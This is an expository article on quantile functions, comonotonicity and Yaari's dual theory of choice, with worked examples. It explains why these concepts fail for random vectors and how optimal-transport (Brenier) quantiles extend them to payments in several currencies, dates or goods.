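# Quantiles and comonotonicity for random vectors: comparing risky payments in several currencies, dates and goods

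## Quantiles, comonotonicity and the dual theory of choice for a single payment

Quantiles and comonotonicity are concepts from probability theory that economists, actuaries and financial mathematicians use to compare risky payments. The quantile function of a payment lists its possible outcomes from worst to best. Two payments are comonotonic when they are high and low in the same circumstances. Both concepts depend on the order of the real line, which ensures that of any two sums of money, one is at least as large as the other. But many risky prospects pay in several units at once, such as dollars and euros, income this year and next, or consumption and clean air. Mathematically, these are random vectors, and vectors have no such order. For example, neither (1,0) nor (0,1) is larger than the other. Economists and mathematicians have extended both concepts to vectors using optimal transport,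 the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least cost. They started from an older theory for payments in a single currency, which includes the "dual theory" of choice that the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1987.

### Payments and their quantile functions

A *prospect* with a single payment is a random variable X, which gives an amount of money in each state of the world. Its distribution function F_X(x) is the probability that X pays x or less. Its *quantile function* Q_X gives, for each probability p between 0 and 1, the smallest amount x with F_X(x) ≥ p. The median is Q_X(1/2), and small values of p correspond to bad outcomes. If U is a random variable uniformly distributed on [0,1], then Q_X(U) has the same distribution as X.

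A decision maker's preferences satisfy *law invariance* when any two prospects with the same distribution are ranked equally. Someone with such preferences is indifferent between receiving 100 dollars if a fair coin lands heads and receiving 100 dollars if it lands tails, and needs to know only the quantile function Q_X to evaluate a prospect X.

The theory uses two comparisons between distributions. Galichon and Henry (2021), in *Dual Theory of Choice with Multivariate Risks*, say that X *first-order stochastically dominates* Y if there are prospects X′ and Y′, with the same distributions as X and Y respectively, such that X′ pays at least as much as Y′ in almost every state. For single payments, this means Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for every p. The second comparison, the *concave order*, concerns risk alone. Y is a *mean-preserving spread* of X if Y has the same distribution as X plus a noise term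 whose expected value is zero whatever the value of X. Equivalently, E[u(Y)] ≤ E[u(X)] for every continuous concave function u, so every risk-averse expected-utility maximiser weakly prefers X.

### Comonotonic payments

Two payments X and Y are *comonotonic* if there are no two states such that X is larger in the first and Y is larger in the second. In symbols, (X(s) − X(s′))(Y(s) − Y(s′)) ≥ 0 for all states s and s′. Santos, Righi and Horta (2024) point out in *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* that Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya used the idea in 1934 under the name "similarly ordered functions". A share and a call option on that share are comonotonic, and so are two layers of one insured loss, where one insurer covers damage up to a limit and another covers damage above it. A constant payment is comonotonic with every payment.

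The following example has four states, each with probability 1/4. Y′ pays the same amounts as Y with the same probabilities, but in different states.

| State | X | Y | X + Y | Y′ | X + Y′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 150 | 10 | 110 |

X and Y are comonotonic. X and Y′ are *anticomonotonic*, which means that X and −Y′ are comonotonic.

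Xu (2014), in *A New Characterization of Comonotonicity and its Application in Behavioral Finance*, collects several conditions that are each equivalent to the definition:

- The joint distribution function is the minimum of the two separate ones: the probability that X ≤ x and Y ≤ y equals min(F_X(x), F_Y(y)). No joint probability can be larger, since the joint event lies inside each of the separate events. In the table, X ≤ 20 and Y ≤ 10 occur together with probability 1/2, whereas X ≤ 20 and Y′ ≤ 10 never occur together.
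- Both payments are nondecreasing functions of one uniform variable U, namely X = Q_X(U) and Y = Q_Y(U).
- Both payments are nondecreasing functions of their sum. If X + Y is 70, then X must be 40 and Y must be 30. If X + Y′ is 50, X could be 0, 20 or 40.

Earlier authors had shown that the pair (X, Y) has the same distribution as (Q_X(U), Q_Y(U)) for any uniform U. Xu constructs a U for which the two pairs are equal with probability one, even when X and Y take some values with positive probability, as they do here. The construction breaks ties at random. In the example, it gives state 1 the values of U between 0 and 1/4, state 2 those between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on.

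It follows that *quantile functions add for comonotonic payments*. If X = Q_X(U) and Y = Q_Y(U), then X + Y = Q_X(U) + Q_Y(U). The function Q_X + Q_Y is nondecreasing, and a nondecreasing function of a uniform variable is the quantile function of the payment it produces, so Q_{X+Y} = Q_X + Q_Y. In the table, the sorted values of X are 0, 20, 40, 100 and those of Y are 10, 10, 30, 50. Adding the two lists gives 10, 30, 70, 150, the sorted values of X + Y. The rule fails for X and Y′. Their sorted lists are the same as those of X and Y, but the sum pays 50, 50, 50, 110 because Y′ pays most where X pays least.

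### The rearrangement inequality

Sorting can also be described without mentioning order, as maximizing a sum of products. If we pair off two lists of numbers, multiply within each pair and add the products, the total is largest when both lists are sorted in the same direction. This is the rearrangement inequality of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, and the proof uses a swap. If a < b in the first list and c < d in the second, and a is paired with d and b with c, then pairing a with c and b with d instead raises the total by (b − a)(d − c), which is positive.

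For a payment and a uniform variable, the version that Galichon and Henry use reads

∫₀¹ t Q_X(t) dt = max { E[XU] : U uniformly distributed on [0,1] }.

The payment X in the table has mean 40. If U is independent of X, then E[XU] = 40 × 1/2 = 20. If U is comonotonic with X, its average values in the four states are 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, and E[XU] = 30. If U runs in the opposite direction, E[XU] = 10. The maximum is 30, which equals the integral on the left-hand side of the equation. The means and variances of X and U are given, so maximising E[XU] also maximises their correlation. The quantile function is therefore the arrangement of the outcomes of X that correlates best with a uniform variable, and the right-hand side of the equation does not require those outcomes to have an order.

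The product is an example of a supermodular function, which is a function of two amounts where raising one never reduces the gain from raising the other. Puccetti and Wang (2015), in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*, review the result that, among all pairs with given separate distributions, comonotonic pairs maximise the expected value of every supermodular function. Convex functions of the sum are supermodular, so a comonotonic sum is the riskiest sum that two given distributions can produce. In the table, X + Y is a mean-preserving spread of X + Y′. Both have mean 65, but X + Y ranges from 10 to 150 and X + Y′ from 50 to 110.

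### Yaari's axioms

Expected utility theory values a prospect X at E[u(X)], where u is a utility function for money. The curvature of u determines how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer, and it is also the only source of risk aversion. Yaari held that these were "horses of different colors" (quoted in Guriev, 1999, *On Microfoundations of the Dual Theory of Choice*). He built a theory in which a decision maker can be risk averse even if every extra dollar is worth the same.

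EconPort's *The Dual Theory* lists five axioms. The first four are law invariance (Yaari's word was neutrality), a complete and transitive ranking, continuity, and respect for first-order stochastic dominance. Expected utility satisfies all of them. The theories part ways at the fifth. The independence axiom of expected utility concerns mixtures of probabilities: if X is at least as good as Y, then a coin toss between X and Z is at least as good as a coin toss between Y and Z. Yaari mixes the payments instead. A half-and-half mixture of 0 and 100 is a sure 50 in his sense, and no coin is involved. His *dual independence* axiom, in the form that later writers call *comonotonic independence*, is:

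If X, Y and Z are pairwise comonotonic and X is at least as good as Y, then αX + (1 − α)Z is at least as good as αY + (1 − α)Z for every α between 0 and 1.

Without the restriction to comonotonic payments, the axiom would be far too strong, because it would make risk aversion impossible. Shifting the payments of X in the table cyclically by one, two and three states gives three more prospects with the same distribution as X, so by law invariance all four rank equal. If independence held for all mixtures of payments, their average would rank equal to them too. This average pays 40, the mean of X, in every state, so every decision maker would have to be indifferent between X and its mean.

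The averaging removes risk because the shifted prospects hedge one another, with one high where another is low. Comonotonic payments cannot do this, which is the usual defence of restricting the independence axiom to them. *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025) interprets the restricted axiom to mean that if two comonotonic acts are equally good, a third act comonotonic with both cannot serve as a hedge and so cannot upset the indifference. In *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms*, Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023) instead imposed independence only for mixtures of anticomonotonic payments, where hedging is greatest. They first expected this to yield Choquet expected utility, a theory of choice under unknown probabilities that Schmeidler had derived from comonotonic independence in 1989. It turned out to imply the unrestricted axiom, so full independence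 follows from cases that Yaari's axiom leaves out.

This defence is incomplete because diminishing marginal utility, like hedging, could change a preference when Z is mixed in. A person who already receives 100 in state 4 may care little for more money there, and a Z that is comonotonic with X pays most in that state. Expected-utility maximisers with a curved u therefore violate comonotonic independence. The axiom rules out diminishing marginal utility as well as hedging effects among comonotonic payments.

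### The value of a payment as a weighted sum of quantiles

Yaari's theorem states that preferences over payments between 0 and 1 satisfy the axioms if and only if they rank payments by

γ(X) = ∫₀¹ f(1 − F_X(t)) dt

for some continuous nondecreasing function f on [0,1]. With the scaling f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, f(q) is the value of a prize of one dollar that comes with probability q. Where f is smooth, integration by parts turns the formula into

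γ(X) = ∫₀¹ φ(u) Q_X(u) du, with φ(u) = f′(1 − u).

This is a weighted sum of quantiles. The weight φ(u) depends on an outcome's rank, not its size. The weights add up to one, so γ(X) is also the certainty equivalent of X, the sure amount that is as good as X.

The proof by Dentcheva and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Common Mathematical Foundations of Expected Utility and Dual Utility Theories*, shows where the linearity comes from. They use law invariance to replace each payment by its quantile function. Since quantile functions add for comonotonic payments, the independence axiom for comonotonic payments becomes an independence axiom for all quantile functions. A separation theorem then yields a linear functional that represents the preferences, and this functional is an integral of the quantile function against weights. The same argument applied to probability distributions yields expected utility.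 They also do not need a common bound on payments. Their theorem guarantees a nondecreasing function w, where w(p) is the total weight of the worst fraction p of outcomes, but it does not guarantee a density φ. They found an error in Guriev's proof that a density always exists.

For a prospect with finitely many outcomes, each outcome receives the increase in w over its own stretch of probability. Let f(q) = q², so that φ(u) = 2(1 − u) and w(p) = 1 − (1 − p)². At p = 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1 the function w equals 7/16, 12/16, 15/16 and 16/16. The four outcomes of X, from worst to best, therefore have weights 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, and

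γ(X) = (7 × 0 + 5 × 20 + 3 × 40 + 1 × 100)/16 = 20.

The mean of X is 40, so this decision maker would give up half the mean to remove the risk. The same weights give γ(Y) = 16.25 and γ(X + Y) = 36.25, which equals γ(X) + γ(Y). For the hedged position, γ(X + Y′) = 53.75. Y′ is therefore worth 17.5 more than Y to the owner of X, although the two are worth the same alone.

### Risk aversion

In this theory a decision maker is risk averse, in the sense of weakly preferring X to all its mean-preserving spreads, if and only if φ is nonincreasing, so that low quantiles carry the heavier weights. This is equivalent to f being convex, and also to w being concave. For example, moving 10 from state 2 of X to state 3 makes the payments 0, 10, 50, 100. The mean stays at 40, but the payment becomes riskier, and with the weights above its value changes by 10 × (3/16 − 5/16) = −1.25. Any transfer from a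 worse state to a better one that preserves the ranking of states changes the value by the amount transferred times the better state's weight minus the worse state's. Such a transfer never raises the value as long as the weights do not increase with rank.

The definition has to cover all mean-preserving spreads. Under expected utility, it is enough that a decision maker prefers the mean of every prospect to the prospect itself, since this already makes u concave. Dentcheva and Ruszczyński show that under the dual theory the same condition implies only w(p) ≥ p, which is weaker than concavity. Suppose the four quarters of the distribution have weights 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, spread evenly within each quarter. The running totals 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 are never below 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so this person always prefers receiving the mean for certain. Yet the transfer from state 2 to state 3 raises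 the value of X by 10 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 1.

### How well the theory describes choices

The dual theory can accommodate the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that expected utility excludes. Many people prefer a sure million to a lottery that pays 5 million with probability 10%, 1 million with probability 89% and otherwise nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of 5 million to an 11% chance of 1 million. With f(q) = q³, the first lottery is worth f(0.99) + 4f(0.10), or about 0.974 million, which is less than the sure million. The 10% chance is worth 0.005 million and the 11% chance about 0.0013 million, so the theory reproduces both choices. The milder f(q) = q² does not reproduce the first choice, because it values the lottery at 1.02 million.

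The theory fits experimental data poorly overall. Guriev cites two studies from 1994, by Harless and Camerer and by Hey and Orme, in which it performed badly even against expected utility. The likely reason is that the theory gives every extra unit of money the same value. This implies, for instance, that an investor who divides a budget between cash and one risky asset puts everything into one or the other, because the value of the mixture is linear in the share. Rank-dependent utility, a more general theory, keeps the weights on ranks but allows a curved utility function u.

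Guriev argues that firms fit the dual theory better than individuals do, and derives the theory from an imperfect credit market. A risk-neutral firm must decide how much cash to withdraw before it learns what a project pays. If the project pays less than the withdrawal, the firm borrows the difference at a high rate, and if it pays more, the firm saves the surplus at a low rate. After choosing the best withdrawal, the firm values the project by a weighted sum of quantiles that uses only two weights. The weight on bad outcomes is the borrowing rate divided by the firm's discount rate, and the weight on good outcomes is the savings rate divided by the discount rate. If the gross rates are 1.20 for loans, 1.00 for savings and 1.10 for discounting, the bad outcomes are the lower half of the distribution, and the discounted value of X is about 37.3 per unit, compared with 40 for a sure payment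 of the same mean.

Such a firm can add up all its receipts in one currency. When the components of a prospect are not perfect substitutes, they cannot be added up this way, and Galichon and Henry regard this as the main drawback of the dual theory. Yaari's multivariate proposal of 1986 removed the drawback only under strong assumptions of independence and separability.

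## Why the univariate definitions do not carry over to vectors

### Payments that are imperfect substitutes

Two units of payment are *perfect substitutes* for a decision maker who would exchange one for the other at the same fixed rate in every state. This decision maker can convert a prospect that pays in both units into a single payment and apply the dual theory. *Pareto efficiency for the concave order and multivariate comonotonicity* (Carlier, Dana and Galichon, 2009) lists cases where no such rate exists: material consumption and labour, consumption at successive dates, and currencies with limited exchangeability. A prospect is then a random vector X = (X₁, …, X_d), with one component, or *attribute*, for each unit.

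Floating exchange rates give rise to *Siegel's paradox*. Suppose a euro costs one dollar today and will be worth either 2 dollars or 50 cents next year, with equal probability. The expected value of the euro is then 1.25 dollars. But a dollar will be worth either half a euro or 2 euros, so its expected value is 1.25 euros. Someone who counts in dollars therefore ranks the euro above the dollar by expected value, and someone who counts in euros ranks them the other way, although both agree about all the probabilities.

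In *Comonotonic Measures of Multivariate Risks*, Ekeland, Galichon and Henry (2021) cite the paradox and the failure of the pure expectations hypothesis for interest rates as cases of imperfect substitution. Under that hypothesis, an investor expects to earn as much from one ten-year bond as from ten successive one-year bonds, and so has no reason to care about maturity. Other units have no exchange rate at all. An oil company probably cannot put a dollar figure on its environmental risk, and a pharmaceutical company may be unwilling to put one on the health hazards of its products.

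Galichon and Henry point out that keeping the attributes separate also makes law invariance easier to defend. For example, someone who will lose the euros they own if a coin lands heads may prefer winning 100 dollars on heads to winning 100 dollars on tails. This preference violates law invariance if the prospect includes only the dollars, but not if it includes both currencies, because the two bets then have different distributions.

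### The Split, Joint and Sure prospects

Three simple prospects with two attributes are enough to test most definitions:

- *Split* pays (1,0) or (0,1), each with probability 1/2.
- *Joint* pays (1,1) or (0,0), each with probability 1/2.
- *Sure* pays (1/2,1/2) for certain.

All three pay 1/2 of each attribute on average. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (Whitmeyer, 2026) compares Split with Sure and gives reasons the difference might matter. If the attributes are the incomes of two groups, Split always gives all the income to one group. An investor may care which currency pays off in which state, and a household may care whether a loss of wages and an illness happen at the same time.

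Expected utility can easily account for such concerns. The table gives the expected utility of each prospect for three concave utility functions of the two attributes.

| Utility function | Split | Joint | Sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| √(x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 0.71 | 1 |
| √x₁ + √x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

With the first function, the attributes are useful only together, like left and right shoes, and Joint is as good as Sure. With the second, they are perfect substitutes, and Split is as good as Sure. With the third, they contribute separately, and Split is as good as Joint. Each indifference is reasonable for some people but not for others. A dual theory for vectors should therefore not impose any of them on everyone, so its quantiles must differ between all three prospects.

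### Sorting the outcomes

To list vectors from worst to best, we need an order on them. The natural one is the componentwise order, in which x ≤ y if no attribute of x exceeds the same attribute of y, but this order is only partial. For example, if a prospect has ten equally likely outcomes, (0,9), (1,8), (2,7), ..., (9,0), no outcome is below any other, so any of the ten could be "the worst 10%". First-order stochastic dominance still makes sense if "at least as much" means at least as much of every attribute, but it leaves many pairs of prospects unranked, including Split and Joint.

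Whitmeyer's framework can make the order more complete by counting more changes as unambiguous improvements. If gaining a dollar and losing one euro cent always counts as an improvement, for example, more pairs of vectors become comparable. But the improvements in this framework form a closed convex cone, so all pairs become comparable only when the cone fills at least a half-space. In the non-trivial case, the order then ranks vectors by their total value at fixed prices. Dictionary order, which compares the first attribute and uses the second only to break ties, also ranks every pair, but it is not continuous, because the tiniest gain in dollars outweighs any loss in euros.

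We can also list the outcomes without ordering them. *Extremal Dependence Concepts* proves that every random vector has the same distribution as some function of a single uniform variable U. For two independent uniform attributes, we can write U as a decimal and use its odd digits for the first attribute and its even digits for the second. This produces the right distribution, but U does not rank the outcomes in any useful sense. Raising U from 0.19 to 0.20, for example, changes the outcome from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.2, 0). The function is not unique either, since any rearrangement of the interval [0,1] gives another that works equally well.

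### Inverting the joint distribution function

The quantile Q_X(p) of a single payment is the smallest x with F_X(x) ≥ p. For a vector (X₁, X₂), the joint distribution function F_X(x₁, x₂) is the probability that X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂. There are usually many minimal vectors at which this function reaches p.

For Split, the joint distribution function is 0 at (0,0), 1/2 at both (1,0) and (0,1), and 1 at (1,1). Split therefore has two "medians", (1,0) and (0,1). For every p above 1/2, the only smallest vector at which the function reaches p is (1,1), which Split never pays.

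With continuous distributions, the smallest vectors form a curve. If the attributes are independent and uniform on [0,1], the joint distribution function is x₁x₂, and the curve for p = 0.1 runs from (0.1, 1) to (1, 0.1). Outcomes below this curve have probability 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or about 33%, whereas outcomes below the 10% quantile of a continuous one-dimensional payment have probability 10%. So even if we accept a whole curve as the quantile, it does not mark off the worst tenth of the distribution.

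Some measures of risk return a set, or a vector with a separate figure for each attribute. In *Risk measurement of joint risk of portfolios*, Gong, Hu and Wei (2022) trace these measures to portfolios in several currencies with liquidation problems, for which researchers proposed measuring risk in physical units. This may suit a regulator who sets a reserve for each currency. A theory of choice has to rank all prospects, so it would also need a complete order on the sets or vectors.

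### Quantiles for each attribute separately

Another option is to compute an ordinary quantile function for each attribute. In both Split and Joint, each attribute is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each, so Split and Joint have the same two quantile functions. If we try to rebuild Split from these functions with one uniform variable U, as (Q₁(U), Q₂(U)), we get Joint.

The separate distributions of the attributes do not capture the dependence between them. For any q between 0 and 1/2, a prospect that pays (1,1) and (0,0) with probability q each, and (1,0) and (0,1) with probability 1/2 − q each, has the same separate distributions as Split and Joint. Split has q = 0, Joint has q = 1/2, and two independent coin tosses give q = 1/4.

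The standard way to describe dependence is a *copula*, a joint distribution function C on [0,1]^d whose components are each uniform. According to Sklar's theorem, every joint distribution function has the form

F_X(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)),

where F₁, …, F_d are the distribution functions of the attributes. The copula is unique if these are continuous. Attribute-by-attribute quantiles contain the same information as F₁, …, F_d and none about C.

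Yaari's multivariate theory of 1986 avoids the problem by assuming that the attributes are independent, so the separate distributions determine the joint one. A separability axiom reduces the rest of the problem to one attribute at a time. Galichon and Henry judge that this "essentially removes the multidimensional nature of the problem". Of the three prospects above, only Sure has independent attributes, and it has no risk. Few applications fit the assumption. The dollar values of the euro and the Swiss franc tend to move together, and so do a worker's earnings in successive years.

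### Adding attributes at fixed prices

Suppose instead that we value each attribute at a fixed price and apply the univariate theory to the total. With a price of 1/2 for each attribute, Split and Sure are both worth 1/2 in both states, so they become identical whatever the attitude to risk. Joint remains distinct because it is worth 1 in one state and 0 in the other.

Unequal prices can distinguish Split from Sure, but the same problem arises with other gambles. At prices of 2/3 and 1/3, Split is worth 2/3 or 1/3 and so differs from Sure. But a coin toss between (1,0) and (0,2) is now worth 2/3 in both states, the same as (1/2, 1) for certain. At any fixed prices, some different bundles have equal total value, and a gamble between two such bundles counts as riskless. Whitmeyer's solution is to evaluate each prospect at many price vectors and average the results.

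### Comonotonicity based on the componentwise order

Comonotonicity is also hard to extend to vectors. Puccetti and Scarsini (2010), in *Multivariate comonotonicity*, examined several extensions and found that naive ones lose some of comonotonicity's main properties. Panyasakulwong (2018), in *Multivariate Comonotonicity*, a student thesis based on their article, sets out three definitions that use only the componentwise order. Let X and Y be prospects with d attributes each, and let s and s′ be any two states.

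- X and Y are *strongly comonotonic* if either X(s) ≤ X(s′) and Y(s) ≤ Y(s′), or both inequalities hold in the opposite direction.
- X and Y are *π-comonotonic* if X_i and Y_i are comonotonic payments for every attribute i. The letter π stands for projection.
- X and Y are *weakly comonotonic* if X(s) ≤ X(s′) holds exactly when Y(s) ≤ Y(s′) holds.

Apart from ties, strong comonotonicity implies π-comonotonicity, which implies weak comonotonicity, and all three reduce to the usual definition when d = 1. The weak definition is slightly too strict about ties. For example, a constant payment of 5 and a coin toss that pays 0 or 1 are comonotonic in the usual sense, but they fail the weak definition because 5 ≤ 5 still holds when the two outcomes are swapped, while 0 ≤ 1 does not.

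Panyasakulwong tests the definitions against four properties of comonotonicity for single payments. Any two distributions are the marginals of some comonotonic pair, and the pair's joint distribution is unique. Every payment is comonotonic with itself. Two comonotonic payments with the same distribution are equal with probability one, since both are the same function of one uniform variable.

| Definition | A pair exists for any two distributions | Joint distribution is unique | X is comonotonic with itself | Equal distributions imply X = Y |
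|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strong | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| π | No | Yes, if continuous | Yes | Yes |
| Weak | No | No | Yes | No |

*Strong comonotonicity* requires all 2d attributes of the two prospects to be comonotonic with one another. Two prospects can therefore be strongly comonotonic only if the attributes within each one rise and fall together. A prospect with independent, non-constant attributes fails this condition, so it is not strongly comonotonic even with itself. For instance, if its attributes are uniform on [0,1], it can pay (0.2, 0.8) in one state and (0.8, 0.2) in another, and neither vector is larger. Split's attributes do not rise and fall together either, so it is not strongly comonotonic with any prospect, including Sure, although in one dimension a constant payment is comonotonic with every other payment.

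*π-comonotonicity* does better, because it compares dollars only with dollars and euros only with euros. Every prospect is π-comonotonic with itself. But two distributions permit a π-comonotonic pair only if they share a copula, and Split and Joint do not. In a π-comonotonic pair, the first attributes of Split and Joint would have to be equal, since both are coin tosses between 0 and 1, and so would the second attributes. The two prospects would then be equal in every state, which is impossible because their distributions differ.

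Panyasakulwong states that the joint distribution of a π-comonotonic pair is always unique. This is true for continuous attributes but can fail for discrete ones, where the copula is not unique. Let X pay (0,0), (0,1) or (1,0), and let Y pay (1,1), (0,1) or (1,0), each with probability 1/3. One π-comonotonic arrangement pairs (0,0) with (1,1), and pairs (0,1) and (1,0) with themselves. Another pairs (0,0) with (0,1), (0,1) with (1,1), and (1,0) with itself. Both arrangements make X₁ comonotonic with Y₁ and X₂ comonotonic with Y₂.

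*Weak comonotonicity* permits more pairs. For example, a prospect is weakly comonotonic with the prospect that results from exchanging its two attributes, even if their copulas differ, because the exchange preserves all componentwise comparisons. But no pairing of the outcomes of Split and Joint satisfies this definition either, because Joint's outcomes are comparable with each other and Split's are not.

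The definition is also too permissive when no outcomes are comparable. Let Split′ pay (0,1) when Split pays (1,0), and (1,0) when Split pays (0,1). The two prospects have the same distribution but are never equal. They are weakly comonotonic because (1,0) and (0,1) are not comparable, so there are no inequalities to violate. Split is also weakly comonotonic with itself, so the distributions of two weakly comonotonic prospects do not determine their joint distribution.

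### Consequences for the independence axiom

These failures matter for the theory of choice because the usual defence of Yaari's independence axiom is that comonotonic payments do not hedge each other. Split and Split′ hedge each other perfectly, since their average pays (1/2,1/2) in both states. Suppose we nevertheless adopted the axiom for weakly comonotonic prospects. Split and Split′ are equally good by law invariance, so mixing each of them half-and-half with Split′ should preserve the indifference. The first mixture is Sure and the second is Split′, so every decision maker would have to be indifferent between Split and Sure. Unrestricted independence forces the same kind of indifference for single payments.

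The stricter definitions make the axiom too weak. Under strong comonotonicity, it would never apply to Split. Under π-comonotonicity, it would apply among prospects that share a copula but never to Split and Joint together. On its own, it would then barely restrict how the weights a decision maker puts on the quantiles of prospects with different kinds of dependence relate to each other.

Another definition along the same lines would not help. Panyasakulwong includes a theorem about weak comonotonicity in arbitrary partially ordered spaces. If any set of outcomes in one space could be paired with any set in the other, then either both orders would be complete or every pairing would be weakly comonotonic. The proof uses two comparable outcomes in one space and two incomparable outcomes in the other, as with Joint and Split. Apart from ties, any definition that implies weak comonotonicity has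 the same problem.

Puccetti and Scarsini conclude that the multivariate case needs more structure than the univariate one. The scalar product, x·y = x₁y₁ + … + x_d y_d, is defined for every pair of vectors, including pairs that the componentwise order cannot rank. The rearrangement inequality requires only such products. The definition they favour, *c-comonotonicity*, uses scalar products instead of the componentwise order and requires the joint distribution of X and Y to maximise E[X·Y].

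## Multivariate quantiles defined by optimal transport

For a single payment, the quantile function is the arrangement of the outcomes that has the highest correlation with a uniform variable. Galichon and Henry define quantiles for vectors in the same way, replacing the uniform variable with a random vector and the ordinary product with the scalar product.

### The maximal correlation functional

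The definition starts from a *reference distribution* μ on d-dimensional space, which replaces the uniform distribution on [0,1]. With two attributes, μ could be the uniform distribution on the unit square, for example, or the standard normal distribution in the plane. The *maximal correlation functional* of a prospect X is

ρ_μ(X) = sup { E[X·U] : U distributed as μ }.

The distributions of X and U are both given, so the only choice is which values of U go with which outcomes of X. This assumes enough states for a continuous U to exist alongside X. Since X·U = X₁U₁ + … + X_dU_d and all the means are fixed, the best U maximises the sum of the covariances between each attribute and the matching coordinate of U.

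Carlier and colleagues recall that when d = 1, ρ_μ(X) is the integral of the product of the quantile functions of X and U. With μ uniform on [0,1], this is the integral of t Q_X(t), which was 30 in the four-state example. Ekeland and colleagues use ρ_μ to measure risk, but defining quantiles requires only the U that attains it.

With several attributes, it may be impossible to maximize every covariance at once. Let μ be uniform on the unit square, so U₁ and U₂ are independent. Each attribute of Split is a fair coin toss between 0 and 1, so E[X₁U₁] is at most 3/8, and it reaches 3/8 only if X₁ pays exactly when U₁ is above 1/2. The same holds for the second attribute. But Split always pays exactly one of the two attributes, so both terms could reach 3/8 only if U₂ were below 1/2 whenever U₁ was above it, which is impossible because they are independent. The best U is therefore a compromise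 between the two attributes, and ρ_μ is less than 3/4. This compromise depends on how the attributes vary together, which attribute-by-attribute quantiles do not capture.

### The transport problem

Finding the best U is an optimal transport problem. Gaspard Monge posed the first such problem in 1781, about moving piles of earth into given structures at the least cost. Suppose that moving a unit of mass from u to x costs c(u, x). A *transport map* T sends each point u to a single point T(u), such that T(U) has the same distribution as X. Monge's problem is to find the transport map with the lowest expected cost E[c(U, T(U))].

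Leonid Kantorovich, who rediscovered the problem in 1938, allowed the mass at one point to go to several destinations. We then choose among all joint distributions in which U and X each have their given distribution. *An Econometrician's Guide to Optimal Transport* (Galichon and Henry, 2026) explains that an optimal joint distribution exists under very weak conditions, but an optimal map may not. For instance, if μ puts all its mass on one point, no map can turn it into the distribution of a coin toss.

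For quantiles, the relevant cost is half the squared distance between u and x. Fahli and Galichon (2026), in *Optimal Transport in Economics*, expand it:

½‖u − x‖² = ½‖u‖² + ½‖x‖² − u·x.

The expected values of the first two terms depend only on the separate distributions of X and U, so no rearrangement can change them. Minimising the expected squared distance is therefore the same as maximising E[X·U].

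### Brenier's theorem

The French mathematician Yann Brenier showed that this particular problem has a unique solution and that the solution is a map. In the form that Fahli and Galichon give, the theorem has two conditions: μ has a density, and both U and X have finite second moments. Then exactly one joint distribution of U and X maximises E[X·U], and under it

X = ∇V(U) with probability one,

where V is a convex function and ∇V is its gradient, the vector of its partial derivatives. The gradient is unique except on a set of μ-probability zero. The original proof, by Brenier (1991), in *Polar Factorization and Monotone Rearrangement of Vector-Valued Functions*, required μ to live on a bounded region.

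Galichon and Henry define the *μ-quantile function* of X as this gradient, Q_X = ∇V. It maps each point u of the reference space to a vector of payments. It satisfies ρ_μ(X) = E[Q_X(U)·U], the vector version of the rearrangement formula for single payments. In one dimension, the derivatives of convex functions are exactly the nondecreasing functions, so when μ is uniform on [0,1], Q_X is the ordinary quantile function.

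It is easy to verify that such a gradient is optimal. The *convex conjugate* of V is V*(x) = sup_u [u·x − V(u)]. By this definition, u·x ≤ V(u) + V*(x) for all u and x, with equality when x = ∇V(u). Taking expected values gives

E[X·U] ≤ E[V(U)] + E[V*(X)].

The right-hand side is the same for every arrangement of U and X, and setting X = ∇V(U) attains it. So to find the μ-quantile function, we only need a convex function whose gradient turns U into a vector with the distribution of X. This gradient is unique by the theorem.

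The condition that μ has a density rules out cases like this one from *Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Measure-Preserving Maps* (McCann, 1995). Let U lie on the horizontal segment from (−1,0) to (1,0) and X on the vertical segment from (0,−1) to (0,1). Then X·U is always zero, so all arrangements are equally good.

### Cyclical monotonicity

"Nondecreasing" is a condition on pairs of points: if u is larger than u′, then Q(u) is at least Q(u′). The natural analogue for vectors is

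(Q(u) − Q(u′))·(u − u′) ≥ 0.

If this fails, exchanging the outcomes at u and u′ raises the sum of scalar products, just as a swap does in the proof of the rearrangement inequality. In one dimension, a list that no swap can improve is sorted and therefore optimal, but in two or more dimensions, rearranging three or more points at once may still raise the sum.

For example, a quarter turn of the plane sends (1,0) to (0,1), (0,1) to (−1,0), (−1,0) to (0,−1), and (0,−1) to (1,0). Each point is perpendicular to its outcome, so the four scalar products add up to 0. Exchanging the outcomes of any two points leaves the sum at 0. But if every outcome is moved to the next point in the cycle, each is paired with the point equal to it, and the sum rises to 4.

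The right condition therefore covers cycles of every length. A set of pairs (u, x) is *cyclically monotone* if, for any finite number of pairs (u₁, x₁), …, (u_k, x_k) in the set,

x₁·u₁ + x₂·u₂ + … + x_k·u_k ≥ x₁·u₂ + x₂·u₃ + … + x_k·u₁.

In economic terms, Fahli and Galichon describe this as a test of whether reassigning partners around a cycle could raise total output. An arrangement that maximises E[X·U] must pass the test, because otherwise a reassignment would increase E[X·U] without changing either distribution. Rockafellar proved that every cyclically monotone set consists of points u paired with slopes of a single convex function at u. Where the function is differentiable, the gradient is the only slope.

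McCann used cyclical monotonicity to remove the moment conditions from Brenier's theorem. His existence proof has three steps:

1. Approximate both distributions by n equally likely points. There are finitely many ways to pair them, and the pairing with the largest sum of scalar products is cyclically monotone.
2. Let n grow. The limiting joint distribution is still cyclically monotone, because each inequality involves only finitely many pairs.
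3. Apply Rockafellar's theorem to obtain V. A convex function can fail to be differentiable only on a set of dimension d − 1, so if μ gives no mass to such sets, then X = ∇V(U) with probability one.

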